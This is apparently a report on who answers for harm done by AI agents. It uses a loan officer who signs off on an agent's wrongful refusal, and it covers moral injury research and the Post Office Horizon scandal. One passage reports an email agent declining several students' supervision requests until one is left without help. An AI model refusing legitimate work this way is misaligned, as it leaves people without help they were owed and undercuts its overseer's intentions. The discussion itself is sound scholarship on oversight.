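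Smith and colleagues discuss a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The model rated asthmatic patients as lower risk because hospitals had given them such intensive care that they died less often than others. No hospital ever used the model. If one had used it to decide whom to send home, an asthmatic patient who needed intensive care could have died. Smith and colleagues think the developer and the clinician could share responsibility for such a death, since the clinician should also have known that asthma was dangerous.

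The argument is persuasive when someone took an unreasonable risk. But a company might test an agent carefully, warn its users and prevent far more harm than it causes. Any remaining harm may then be nobody's fault, like a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. If that counts as a responsibility gap, societies have long lived with such gaps.

The blame is harder to trace to a choice the loan officer made. She accepted the job, but perhaps years before her employer introduced the agents. Smith and colleagues describe similar pressure on a doctor. A national health body approves an AI system, so the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it. The doctor's insurer also expects the doctor to use it, and the patient asks for it. The doctor can still refuse, but is less free than the company that chose to sell the system.

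Pressure alone doesn't make a choice involuntary. Most people work because they need the money, and needing to pay rent doesn't excuse a nurse who steals drugs. What someone knew they were agreeing to matters more. A bus driver who takes a job without knowing that the company neglects its buses' brakes isn't to blame when they fail. If she notices the brakes getting soft and keeps driving, she is partly to blame, though less so if she reported them and her boss threatened to fire her.

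By staying in her job, the loan officer agreed to do it in good faith, but not to every mistake the agents might make. If she had told her manager in March that she couldn't read sixty files a day, she would have done about as much as anyone could fairly ask. If she had noticed several false matches and said nothing for a year, she would deserve some blame, even if she couldn't afford to lose her job.

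### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps can sometimes be good. He focuses on tragic choices, where moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies all of them, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, leave it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher thinks leaving it to a machine can do less harm than leaving it to another person, because no one then has to carry the burden. But this works only if people accept that no one is responsible for the choice.

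The baker's refusal was a mistake, not a tragic choice in this sense, and a responsibility gap would only have protected the people who could have prevented it. Even in the ventilator case, requiring a doctor to approve the software's choice of patient could undo the benefit, because the doctor would still carry the burden but have less say in the decision.

The relief may also go to the wrong person. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), a laboratory experiment, suggests that decision-makers can shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people. The researchers warn that this could encourage people to hand over morally sensitive decisions. At the baker's bank, the manager delegated the work and the officer only signed what came back. If the result applies to banks, only the manager would feel less guilty.

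### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who sees the accident will regret it, but the driver will regret that he was the one who did it, and will probably want to make up for it. Williams called this agent-regret. Others will rightly tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but they would find it disturbing if he agreed too quickly and drove on. Williams writes, in a passage that Goetze quotes, that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which the absence of fault doesn't remove.

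People often call this feeling guilt, although guilt in the strict sense includes the belief that one has done wrong. The driver's feeling isn't irrational, because he did kill the child, but it isn't evidence that he drove badly. So if the loan officer can't stop thinking about the baker, her manager shouldn't treat this as an admission of fault. She may have good reason to feel bad even if she wasn't at fault. Whether the feeling harms her is a separate, psychological question.

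The officer's click was one cause of the refusal, but the comparison works only if it was the kind of cause that calls for agent-regret. In the first of two examples in Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet roads. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks both people contributed to it and can fittingly feel agent-regret.

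In the other example, Dan's settings make the car speed up. Carol's backup system also has a fault, which would have made the car speed up if Dan's settings hadn't done so first. The backup's fault didn't contribute to the accident, so Kiener thinks only Dan has to answer for it.

The officer's click resembles Dan's tyres, because the letter couldn't go out without it. A colleague who would have signed the file if the officer had been ill resembles Carol's backup. So it can be fitting for the officer to feel agent-regret even if everybody else in her department would have done the same, although that would suggest the fault lay with the job. If the letter went out at five o'clock whether or not she clicked, her signature would be only a record, and at most she would have failed to stop the refusal.

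Even so, the lorry driver knows which child he hit. The officer signs forty-four unread files a day and can be fairly sure some contain mistakes, but she doesn't know which. She may never find out about most of the people affected, and Williams's example doesn't cover what she should feel about them.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze explains the lorry driver's position with the idea of moral entanglement. People are morally entangled with an outcome when it is unclear where their agency ends and something else's begins. For example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would seem to have misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

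Goetze draws on the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that people sometimes ought to take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, even if they aren't already responsible for them. This means taking on some of the duties of a person at fault, such as apologising, explaining what happened or making amends. Refusing can itself be wrong. So people can owe an explanation and repair without deserving any blame.

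Goetze mainly has the designers of autonomous systems in mind. They choose the training data and decide when the system is ready, so their intentions shape its behaviour even if they can't predict it. On this account, the engineer who let the agent accept close matches is deeply entangled in the baker's refusal. The officer didn't design the system, but she used its output and put her name to it, so she is probably entangled to some extent.

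Goetze also thinks entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. This helps explain why parents have to do more about their children's behaviour than citizens do about their government's. Awkwardly, it also implies that an officer at the bank who takes pride in being a fair lender would owe the baker more than a colleague who works only for the salary. Conscientious people may well feel worse about mistakes, but it is less clear that they owe more. A bank could also take advantage of them by letting them apologise for a system it has no plans to fix.

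The officer's duties also depend on what she can do. She can reopen the file, tell the baker whose judgment it was and correct the bank's record. Compensating him for the shop and changing the matching rule are the bank's duties, because she can't do either.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, much as they can give consent, but that they can't make themselves liable to blame and punishment this way. That seems right for the officer, who can undertake to explain a decision by signing it but can't make herself guilty of a mistake she had no fair chance to catch.

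### Too many responsible people, or too little responsibility?

Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He defends what he calls strict moral answerability. Under this view, people have to answer for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and their activity obliged them to guard against that kind of harm. Every driver has a duty to avoid hitting pedestrians, so the lorry driver owes the child's parents an answer even though he drove perfectly well. His answer can simply be that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

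The driver still owes an answer, but he can escape blame by showing that he was careful. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, care is no defence.

Kiener bases the argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If parents have a reason to take their children to the beach today and fail to do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. The driver had a reason to protect the child and can no longer do so. The next best thing includes answering questions from the child's parents, and it would be insulting to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener regards this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as conclusive proof.

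By this standard, the baker could demand an answer from the officer, the manager, the engineer and the designer of the summary. Each would be fully answerable, because Kiener doesn't think each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. The size of someone's contribution may still affect how strong their obligation is and who should answer first.

In *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, Giessler (2026) summarises Luciano Floridi's idea of "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone involved with an AI agent bears some responsibility for the harm it causes, but no one bears enough to be held accountable. The user intends the goal but not the harm, the operator sets the agent up but doesn't choose the particular act, and the developer builds the system but not the harmful behaviour.

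This claim seems to depend on the pie that Kiener rejects if it is read as a moral one, but it is more convincing as a description of organisations. The baker may be entitled to answers from four people, but he knows the name of only one, and each of them can honestly point to the others. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. If those who contributed most should answer first, the bank gets the order backwards by putting the officer's name on the letter.

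Kiener and Matthias also disagree less than it seems. Even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for a truly unforeseeable harm, Kiener can be right that several people still have to explain it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate continues an older one about how much weight to give "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and blame.

### Responsibility before the agent acts

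Most of these arguments start from harm that has already happened, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, start before the agent acts. They think that approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent and that reviewing only overall patterns would catch some harms too late, so they want more of the oversight to happen in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) made a similar proposal, advance control directives, for autonomous weapons.

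In anticipatory oversight, the person in charge first writes an agenda covering the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Over a week, the agent declines several requests from students for supervision. Each refusal may look reasonable alone, but together they leave a student without help. When the leader reads the record, she realises that supervision matters more to her than her instructions suggested, and she changes them. Baum and colleagues judge her responsibility by whether her agenda and inspections were good enough for someone in her role, not by whether she foresaw a particular email.

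The student can demand an answer from her. She might justify what happened by showing that the agent set the right priorities, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda was inadequate but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the agent ignored good instructions because of a software flaw, the provider has to answer too.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of answerability without fault. He thinks people are answerable for something only if they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the group leader had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions.

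This is a good reply in her case, because she wrote the agent's instructions. But Baum and colleagues go further, saying that anyone with a duty to guard against a harm has had such an opportunity. The loan officer is close to a counterexample. Her bank gave her the duty to prevent wrongful refusals but few ways to do it. She couldn't tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a business name didn't match exactly. Either she never had the full duty, or she had it without a fair chance to fulfil it. The people who set the agents' rules did have a fair chance to prevent wrongful refusals.

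Baum and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that an employer's policies can limit what an overseer writes into the agenda. They also leave aside cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge. Those cases include many large workplaces, among them the baker's bank. Their account works better for a self-employed lawyer who sets up her own research agent.

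Agendas and inspection records could also become paperwork that gives only an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues say that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if they can't properly oversee it. That would make the decision to deploy it part of the overseer's responsibility, but the officer at the bank didn't make that decision.

### Clear lines of human accountability

With so many people involved, it may seem simpler to put one person in charge and hold that person accountable. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* defends a less simple form of clear human accountability in government. Officials have a reason to fear punishment, but punishing an AI system would have no reliable effect because an operator can erase its memory or change what it responds to.

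If people treat the system as responsible anyway, they create an "ethics sink", the framework's term for a situation in which this mistake hides a responsibility gap. According to the framework, ethics sinks come from decisions about how to design the technology and the organisation around it, so using AI doesn't make them inevitable.

This is a good argument for making sure that the baker can reach a person who has to deal with his complaint, but not for blaming whoever signed the letter. Under the framework, people can't legitimately receive credit or blame for outputs that they have no way to verify. Verifying an output doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally. For example, if a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, an official can read the documents and see whether it found the right ones. The loan officer could have caught the false match in a minute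 if whoever decided what her summary would show had included the baker's business name beside the name on the judgment.

The framework also describes a "public service bargain", in which officials give up some of their freedom to decide in return for more job security and little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The loan officer has lost much of her discretion but can still be blamed.

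In her bank, accountability leads to directors, not to elected politicians as in a government department. But the same reasoning suggests that a complaint about the baker's loan should go from the officer to the manager who set her quota and the engineer who allowed close matches, and then to the directors if neither fixes the problem.

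## What is moral injury, and how does it arise in medicine and war?

Even if the loan officer did nothing wrong, she may feel terrible about the baker. Most people who feel terrible about something at work get over it. Those who don't may have a moral injury, which is lasting guilt, shame, loss of trust or loss of meaning after an event that violated their moral beliefs. Researchers call the event "potentially morally injurious" because most people who go through one don't develop serious symptoms. The idea comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who treated soldiers, and it later spread to medicine. The main scales and surveys cover soldiers, clinicians and first responders, so they are only indirect evidence about people who sign off on the work of AI agents.

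### Betrayal by someone in charge

Jonathan Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, drew on twenty years as the psychiatrist of a Boston programme for the most troubled Vietnam veterans. His patients' stories reminded him of Achilles in Homer's *Iliad*. Agamemnon, the Greek commander, seizes the captive woman Achilles holds as his prize of honour in front of the troops. Shay compares this to taking away a soldier's Medal of Honor. Achilles then cuts himself off from the others.

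Shay defines moral injury as a betrayal of "what's right" by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. He thinks such a betrayal can destroy the ability to trust. People come to expect harm and humiliation from everyone, so they strike first, keep to themselves or lie to protect themselves. In his experience, the body also reacts as it would to a physical attack and stays ready for the next one. He adds that armies can address this kind of injury by training and supporting better leaders.

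### Breaking one's own moral code

*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) focuses more on what soldiers do themselves. It defines a morally injurious event as one that goes against a person's deeply held moral beliefs, whether they did it, failed to prevent it, saw it or only heard about it. One study it cites found that Vietnam veterans who had killed someone but seen only light combat had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than veterans who had seen heavy combat without killing anyone. If danger alone explained the symptoms, the veterans of heavy combat should have had more of them.

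Shay gives the example of a Marine sniper in Fallujah, Iraq, who found an enemy sniper who had shot several Marines. Through his scope, he saw that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed that the rules of engagement allowed the shot and that his duty to the other Marines required it. He fired and watched the bullet land. No leader had betrayed him, so his case fits the definition of Litz and colleagues but not Shay's. A Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind could suffer both kinds of moral injury, and Shay thinks either can lead to the other.

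The two definitions imply different injuries because people who think they did something terrible tend to feel ashamed, while people whose leaders betrayed them tend to feel angry and stop trusting others. Brett Litz, who led the 2009 work, now accepts both definitions. *Moral injury* (Litz, 2025) distinguishes a shame-related form ("I am not the good person I thought I was") from a form related to violated trust ("I have lost faith in humanity").

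Someone who takes the blame for what a system did fits Shay's definition better. The bank told the officer to clear sixty files a day and then recorded the decision to refuse the baker as her error. The bank has legitimate authority over her, and punishing people for following instructions is a fairly clear betrayal of what's right. The stakes may not be high enough to meet the definition, though. A closed shop and a damaged career are serious, but Shay's cases mostly involve life and death.

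But the officer also pressed the button. If she decides that she ruined the baker because she is careless, her injury would be closer to the kind Litz and colleagues described in 2009. Regretting her part wouldn't by itself be an injury, since agent-regret can be a healthy response to having caused harm. The difference between shame and betrayal also affects what would help her. Hearing that it wasn't her fault might ease her shame, but it could make the betrayal feel worse, because she would have even less idea why the bank had punished her.

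### What physicians objected to in "burnout"

Simon Talbot, a surgeon, and Wendy Dean, a psychiatrist, brought the term into medicine in *Physicians aren't 'burning out.' They're suffering from moral injury* (2018). They argued that the moral injury of health care is being unable to provide good care. In a follow-up article that ClearHealthCosts (2019) quotes, they accepted that burnout is real and widespread but called it a symptom of "some deeper structural dysfunction" in the health system. Calling a doctor burnt out suggests that the doctor ran out of strength, but Talbot and Dean wanted people to look at what the health system required of the doctor.

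Some evidence supports this. A hospital that thinks its staff are burnt out may send them on a resilience course, but *Moral injury in healthcare workers* (Croak, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) reports that two studies which followed staff over several months found no effect of resilience on the risk of moral injury. Some studies that questioned people only once had suggested that resilience helped.

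Many physicians also recognised themselves in the description. Dean told CPSO Dialogue, the magazine of Ontario's medical regulator, that groups of clinicians say somebody has finally identified the root of their anguish. Their reaction shows that they wanted a term for their experience, but not that they have the same condition as Shay's patients. Talbot and Dean at first called the idea "something of a thought experiment". They also quote the 2009 definition, which is about acts that violate a person's morals, although their main complaint is about being prevented from acting well, which nurses already had a term for.

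### Moral distress, burnout and post-traumatic stress

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in the 1980s. In one of his examples, parents who can't accept a patient's condition press the physicians to continue aggressive treatment. The nurses have to carry out the treatment even though they think it is wrong. They feel partly responsible for it but can't change it.

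*NHS healthcare worker experiences of moral injury* (Higginbottom, Stoeck and colleagues, 2026) defines moral distress as discomfort that may or may not develop into moral injury, which lasts longer and damages a person's sense of who they are morally. Litz uses the term a little differently, for the middle of a scale that runs from moral frustration, which is mild and brief, to moral injury, which seriously impairs a person's life. A study of "moral distress" may therefore be about a particular cause or about any moral trouble of moderate severity.

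| | Usual cause | Typical effects | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral distress | Something prevents a person from doing what seems right | Frustration, anger, guilt, powerlessness | She wants to read every file but can't |
| Moral injury | A serious violation of one's morals, or a betrayal | Lasting shame, guilt, distrust or loss of meaning | She no longer thinks she is a decent person, or no longer trusts anyone at the bank |
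| Burnout | Long-term stress at work | Exhaustion, cynicism, feeling ineffective | Sixty files a day wear her out, even if every decision is correct |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence | Unwanted memories, avoidance, low mood, being constantly on guard | A refused loan wouldn't qualify |

Shay describes PTSD as the persistence of habits that made sense while other people were trying to kill you. On Being's *Beyond PTSD to "Moral Injury"* reports that he compares PTSD to a shrapnel wound and moral injury to the infection or bleeding that kills the soldier. But someone can have moral injury without PTSD, as could a loan officer who was never in danger.

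### From the event to withdrawal

Litz and colleagues proposed a series of steps by which an event becomes an injury. First, the person has to notice that what happened conflicts with their morals. In the military, training and comrades make killing seem normal, so soldiers may not notice the conflict until they leave and return to their families.

The next step depends on how the person explains the event. People are in most danger if they blame a permanent flaw in their character that affects everything they do, and are more likely to recover if they blame extraordinary circumstances that are now over. The loan officer could think "I'm someone who hurts people" or "I had eight hours and sixty files". The second explanation is closer to the truth, but she has another sixty files tomorrow, so it may not comfort her as much as it would a soldier who has come home.

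In this model, guilt is about a particular act and often moves people to make amends, while shame is about the whole person and makes people hide. Someone who hides misses the experiences that might correct the shame, such as telling a friend what happened and remaining friends. The longer this goes on, the surer the person becomes that nobody could forgive them. They may drink heavily, neglect themselves or pull back whenever something starts to go well.

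People respond differently to betrayal. Litz argues that people depend on groups whose members treat one another decently, and that they react to a serious breach with anger, blame and distrust. They too may withdraw, but they do so because they have given up on other people. An officer with this injury might stop reporting false matches because she no longer believes her manager would act on them.

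Part of the model has some support. In a study of 1,248 Vietnam veterans, guilt partly accounted for the association between exposure to atrocities and PTSD. But the finding is correlational, so it can't show that the guilt came before the PTSD.

The workplace seems to matter as well. Croak and colleagues cite research that found a higher risk of moral injury among health workers who had little control over their duties and whose employers put targets before ethical values. Those conditions could also describe the loan desk. In another study, staff who had less support at the start scored higher three months later on a common questionnaire about morally injurious events.

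### The Moral Injury and Distress Scale

For years, researchers mostly asked people whether they had been through a morally injurious event. Some treated the answers as a measure of injury, even though people can go through such an event without being injured by it. The Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS) has separate questions about the event and the symptoms.

According to *Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS)* (2024), a guide from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, people first answer six questions about things they did, failed to do or witnessed, and how much each bothered them. They then describe the event. Anyone who reports one then rates 18 symptoms over the past month from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), for a total between 0 and 72. The symptoms include guilt, withdrawal from others and not asking for support for fear that nobody would understand.

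A score of 27 or more indicates probable moral injury. Since no interview or test can establish who has a moral injury, the scale's developers chose the score that best identified people with other problems. Of those who score 27 or more, about 76% have significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 68% have significant symptoms of depression, 54% report severe guilt and 46% have trouble functioning in daily life. These figures fit somewhat poorly with the idea that moral injury differs from PTSD and impairs people's lives, since most of this group have significant post-traumatic stress symptoms and fewer than half have trouble functioning.

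Litz also objects that 16 of the 18 symptoms, by his count, are consequences of a person's own acts, and only one mentions betrayal by leaders or institutions. If he is right, the scale could miss an officer who feels no guilt but is furious with the bank. Litz isn't neutral, because he led the development of a rival scale, the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, but anyone can check his objection by reading the questions. His scale has seven items about shame and seven about violated trust, and is based on about 150 interviews with service members, veterans and therapists in five countries.

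### How common is moral injury?

The best-known figures for the MIDS come from an online survey of 1,232 American combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders. The survey ran from July to September 2021, during the pandemic, and Griffin, Maguen and colleagues weighted the answers to match the national make-up of each group (*Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, 2025).

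*Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans* (Maguen, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.3% of respondents had been through a potentially morally injurious event and 6.0% had probable moral injury, or about one in eight of those exposed. Probable moral injury was most common among healthcare workers (7.3%), followed by combat veterans (6.5%) and first responders (4.1%).

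In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, Litz, Walker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,002 American veterans using Litz's scale and got a similar result. They found that 44.7% had been exposed and that about 13% of those exposed had moral injury.

Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, returned to the survey of 1,232 people and sorted the exposed respondents into groups with similar patterns of symptoms:

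| Symptoms | People | Average score | Scored 27 or more | Probable PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 482 (74.7%) | 5 | None | 3.5% |
| Moderate | 130 (20.2%) | 23 | 25.4% | 27.7% |
| Severe | 33 (5.1%) | 46 | All | 84.8% |

About 66 of the 645 exposed people, or one in ten, had probable moral injury. They are the severe group (5.1%) and the quarter of the moderate group who also scored 27 or more. This share is lower than the earlier analysis's one in eight partly because the two analyses count exposure differently. The later one doesn't weight the answers, and its 645 exposed people are 52% of the sample, compared with 47.3% in the earlier one.

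Three of the 33 people in the severe group had normal scores for both PTSD and depression, so a doctor who screened only for those conditions would have missed them. These three cases are some evidence, though not much, that moral injury is a separate problem. The groups also differ mainly in how bad the symptoms are. No separate group of angry, betrayed people appeared, perhaps because the scale barely covers betrayal.

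Other scales give very different figures. A review of many studies, *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, found that 45% of health professionals had clinically relevant signs of moral injury on a symptom scale for their profession. By contrast, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* found that 8 of 504 Swedish veterans who had faced a morally challenging situation reached the cut-off on its scale.

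False alarms may explain some of the gap. *Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care* used a German version of the health professionals' scale. Its cut-off identifies 89% of people with a relevant moral injury but also flags 37% of those without one. If 70 of 1,000 nurses had a moral injury, it would flag about 62 of them and 344 others, an apparent rate of 41%. Other versions of the scale may be more accurate, but a bank that gave its loan officers a questionnaire like this could easily conclude that nearly half of them had a moral injury.

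### Clinicians as "second victims"

Research on medical errors addresses some of the same issues without the language of war. In 2000 the physician Albert Wu described in the *British Medical Journal* a young doctor who had missed signs of a dangerous heart condition. Colleagues quickly judged the doctor incompetent, and Wu secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. He called clinicians in this position second victims, the patient being the first.

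In 2007 Amy Waterman and colleagues published a survey of 3,171 physicians in the United States and Canada. After errors, 61% had become more anxious about making another, 44% had lost confidence and 42% had trouble sleeping. Susan Scott and colleagues interviewed 31 clinicians for a 2009 study. They described how clinicians went through initial chaos, then replayed the event and faced an investigation. Some eventually left their role, some carried on but remained troubled, and others learned from the event and did well.

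A second victim isn't necessarily morally injured, because the distress may fade within weeks and doesn't require a betrayal. But the two overlap, and scores on the German scale tend to rise with scores on a questionnaire for second victims. In 2019 Melissa Clarkson and three other patient advocates asked the medical profession to abandon the term "second victim", arguing that calling clinicians victims obscures their responsibility for the harm. That objection applies less to the officer at the baker's bank than it would to the manager who set her quota.

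### The 2025 change to the diagnostic manual

In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association renamed a category in its manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5-TR, from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program, a Harvard research group that worked for the change, announced that the manual now "recognizes moral injury".

The manual now lists moral problems as something that may deserve a clinician's attention, but not as a disorder. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that these problems may include moral dilemmas, moral distress and moral injury. So if a psychiatrist used the category for the loan officer, her record wouldn't show which of these she had.

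Litz thinks clinicians can treat moral injury even if it isn't a disease. They already treat irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue, which he also describes as syndromes rather than mental diseases. But he accepts that courts and insurers may need a clear line between people who have a condition and people who don't, which the new category doesn't provide.

### What is known about treatment

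Litz and colleagues proposed an eight-step treatment in 2009. The patient builds a relationship with the therapist, learns what to expect, revisits the event and examines what it has come to mean. The patient then talks with a kind moral authority, works on making amends and forgiveness, reconnects with other people and plans for the long term. A later version, adaptive disclosure, has twelve sessions and includes compassion training and letter-writing.

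Griffin and colleagues' 2026 analysis lists adaptive disclosure and three other treatments, each tested in at least one randomised or pilot trial. The other three focus on spiritual strength, the effects of having killed, and guilt. But these trials took place before scales for the symptoms of moral injury existed, and most selected patients with PTSD instead, so someone with a moral injury but no PTSD might not have qualified. Litz wrote in November 2024 that no trial had used moral injury as the outcome, so nobody could say that any therapy works for it.

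He expects patients to benefit most from good experiences with other people, such as helping someone or rejoining a group that values them. This seems plausible for shame and isolation, but it is less obvious that it would help someone who still works for the organisation that betrayed them. One NHS employee told Higginbottom and colleagues that managers who boasted about staff support were only "bandaging a wound" they should have prevented. Several staff in that study also felt betrayed again, years after the worst of the pandemic, because they believed the government had never recognised their sacrifices or admitted its mistakes. Only 15 of the original 30 took part in the second round of interviews, and all were still working, so the study probably missed some of the worst affected people.

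### Criticisms of the concept

Researchers still disagree about what moral injury is. Onnink, Correll and colleagues count at least twelve definitions. Litz, who did as much as anyone to popularise the idea, calls its science immature. He found 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in the title, but only 331 were peer-reviewed studies with data.

Most of those data are self-reported. Memories of an event can change with a person's mood, and Litz cites studies in which people reported different traumatic events on two occasions as their PTSD symptoms changed. An officer who becomes depressed for unrelated reasons might look back on an ordinary refusal as a terrible wrong.

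Most studies also question people only once, so they can't separate causes from effects. In the survey of 1,232 people, those with probable moral injury had about six times the odds of ever having attempted suicide, even after Griffin, Maguen and colleagues adjusted for PTSD and depression. The link between moral injury and suicide attempts is worrying and a good reason to ask about both, but it doesn't show that one caused the other, since some of the attempts may have happened before the morally injurious event.

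The term is now also used for many people besides Vietnam veterans. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Moral Injury the Defining Problem of Our Time?* lists prison guards, aid workers and survivors of abuse among them. Their situations can be as grave as a soldier's, so this wider use isn't a problem in itself. Using the term for ordinary frustration is more of a problem. Rosell (2026), in *Complicity in Moral Injury*, interviewed 71 people, mostly NHS staff, and concluded that some were using the term for something milder, such as the stress of working in an overloaded system.

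The MIDS survey had the same difficulty. Of the 924 people who said they had experienced a morally injurious event, 279 gave descriptions that were too vague to judge or didn't fit the definition. One wrote about "personal goals that I did not achieve". By the same definition, a loan officer who is merely sick of her quota may feel some moral distress, but she doesn't have a moral injury.

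## What has answering for automated systems done to people?

No published study appears to have measured moral injury in people who oversee AI agents. The closest direct evidence is two surveys, neither about agents, that asked nurses about moral distress and the AI tools in their hospitals.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The hospital's software gave patients colour-coded risk scores, reordered nurses' task lists by urgency and suggested text for their notes. The nurses answered ten questions about moral distress, including one about feeling pressure to follow a recommendation they disagreed with. They also rated how much constant on-screen prompts had numbed them, known as alert fatigue, and how likely they would be to override the software in eight imagined situations.

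Nurses with more alert fatigue had more moral distress. In the least fatigued group, 13% thought they would probably leave their job within a year, compared with 42% in the most fatigued. The least fatigued nurses averaged 9.4 on a scale of wanting to override alerts, where the lowest possible score is 8, so they would hardly have overridden any. The most fatigued averaged 18.9. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between fatigue and wanting to override alerts. This part of the link was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams.

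The survey can't show how much of the distress came from the software. It had no comparison group without AI, the nurses answered it only once, and its distress questions also covered pressures unrelated to computers. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools. Nurses on rotating or night shifts scored worse on every main measure, as one would expect if exhaustion explained much of the pattern.

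The other survey, *When distress meets technology* (2026), covered critical care nurses. Those with more moral distress had a weaker sense of their own moral integrity, and the study suggests that AI might ease this problem. So the direct evidence doesn't settle whether AI eases or worsens moral distress.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Older systems have done much clearer damage to the people who answered for them. Sub-postmasters run local post office branches in the United Kingdom, usually as self-employed shopkeepers. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, they counted the cash and stock and signed off the accounts. If the branch had less money than Horizon showed it should have, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster.

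Horizon had faults that created false shortfalls. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Sub-postmasters couldn't see most of the underlying records, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble.

Sub-postmasters had even less choice about signing off than the loan officer has. A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon gave them no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. They could pay at once or accept the amount for later settlement, and they had to complete the accounts to keep trading. Some who couldn't pay signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting for accounts she had signed despite a supposed shortfall of about £36,000.

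Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

The public inquiry into the Post Office scandal, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first findings on the human impact in July 2025. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and ten of them had attempted it. Families attributed at least 13 suicides to the scandal. The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025) reports that six of the dead were former sub-postmasters and seven were not. Sir Wyn found that suicidal thoughts were common among people the authorities had prosecuted and among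 those they hadn't.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* lists serious illness, alcohol addiction and bankruptcy among the harms. More than 300 people contributed to a separate listening project. In the Inquiry's *New report outlines how Horizon scandal impacted mental and physical health*, one mother says that she neglected her children and that the stress caused a miscarriage.

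These counts and personal accounts don't give a rate. Bethany Growns and colleagues came closer to one by surveying about 100 people whom the Post Office had wrongly accused or courts had wrongly convicted. About two-thirds had clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and about 60% had significant symptoms of depression. People who were suffering badly may have been more likely to take part, or less able to, so the true rates could be lower or higher.

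The survey didn't measure moral injury, but the sub-postmasters' experience fits Shay's definition well. An institution with legitimate authority over them betrayed what was right, and the stakes included prison. The definition based on breaking one's own moral code fits less well because most of them had done nothing wrong, though it may fit some who signed accounts they knew to be false.

Horizon resembles an agent workflow in that a named person signed for figures they couldn't check. But it was accounting software that recorded transactions and didn't choose steps in pursuit of a goal. Much of the harm also came from the Post Office's response, which was to demand money, end people's contracts and prosecute them. A bank that sends its loan officer on a refresher course does her far less harm, even if its reasoning is just as bad. The case is strong evidence of what can happen when an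 organisation trusts its software over its people and has the power to ruin them, but weak evidence about the effects of ordinary blame at work.

### Robodebt

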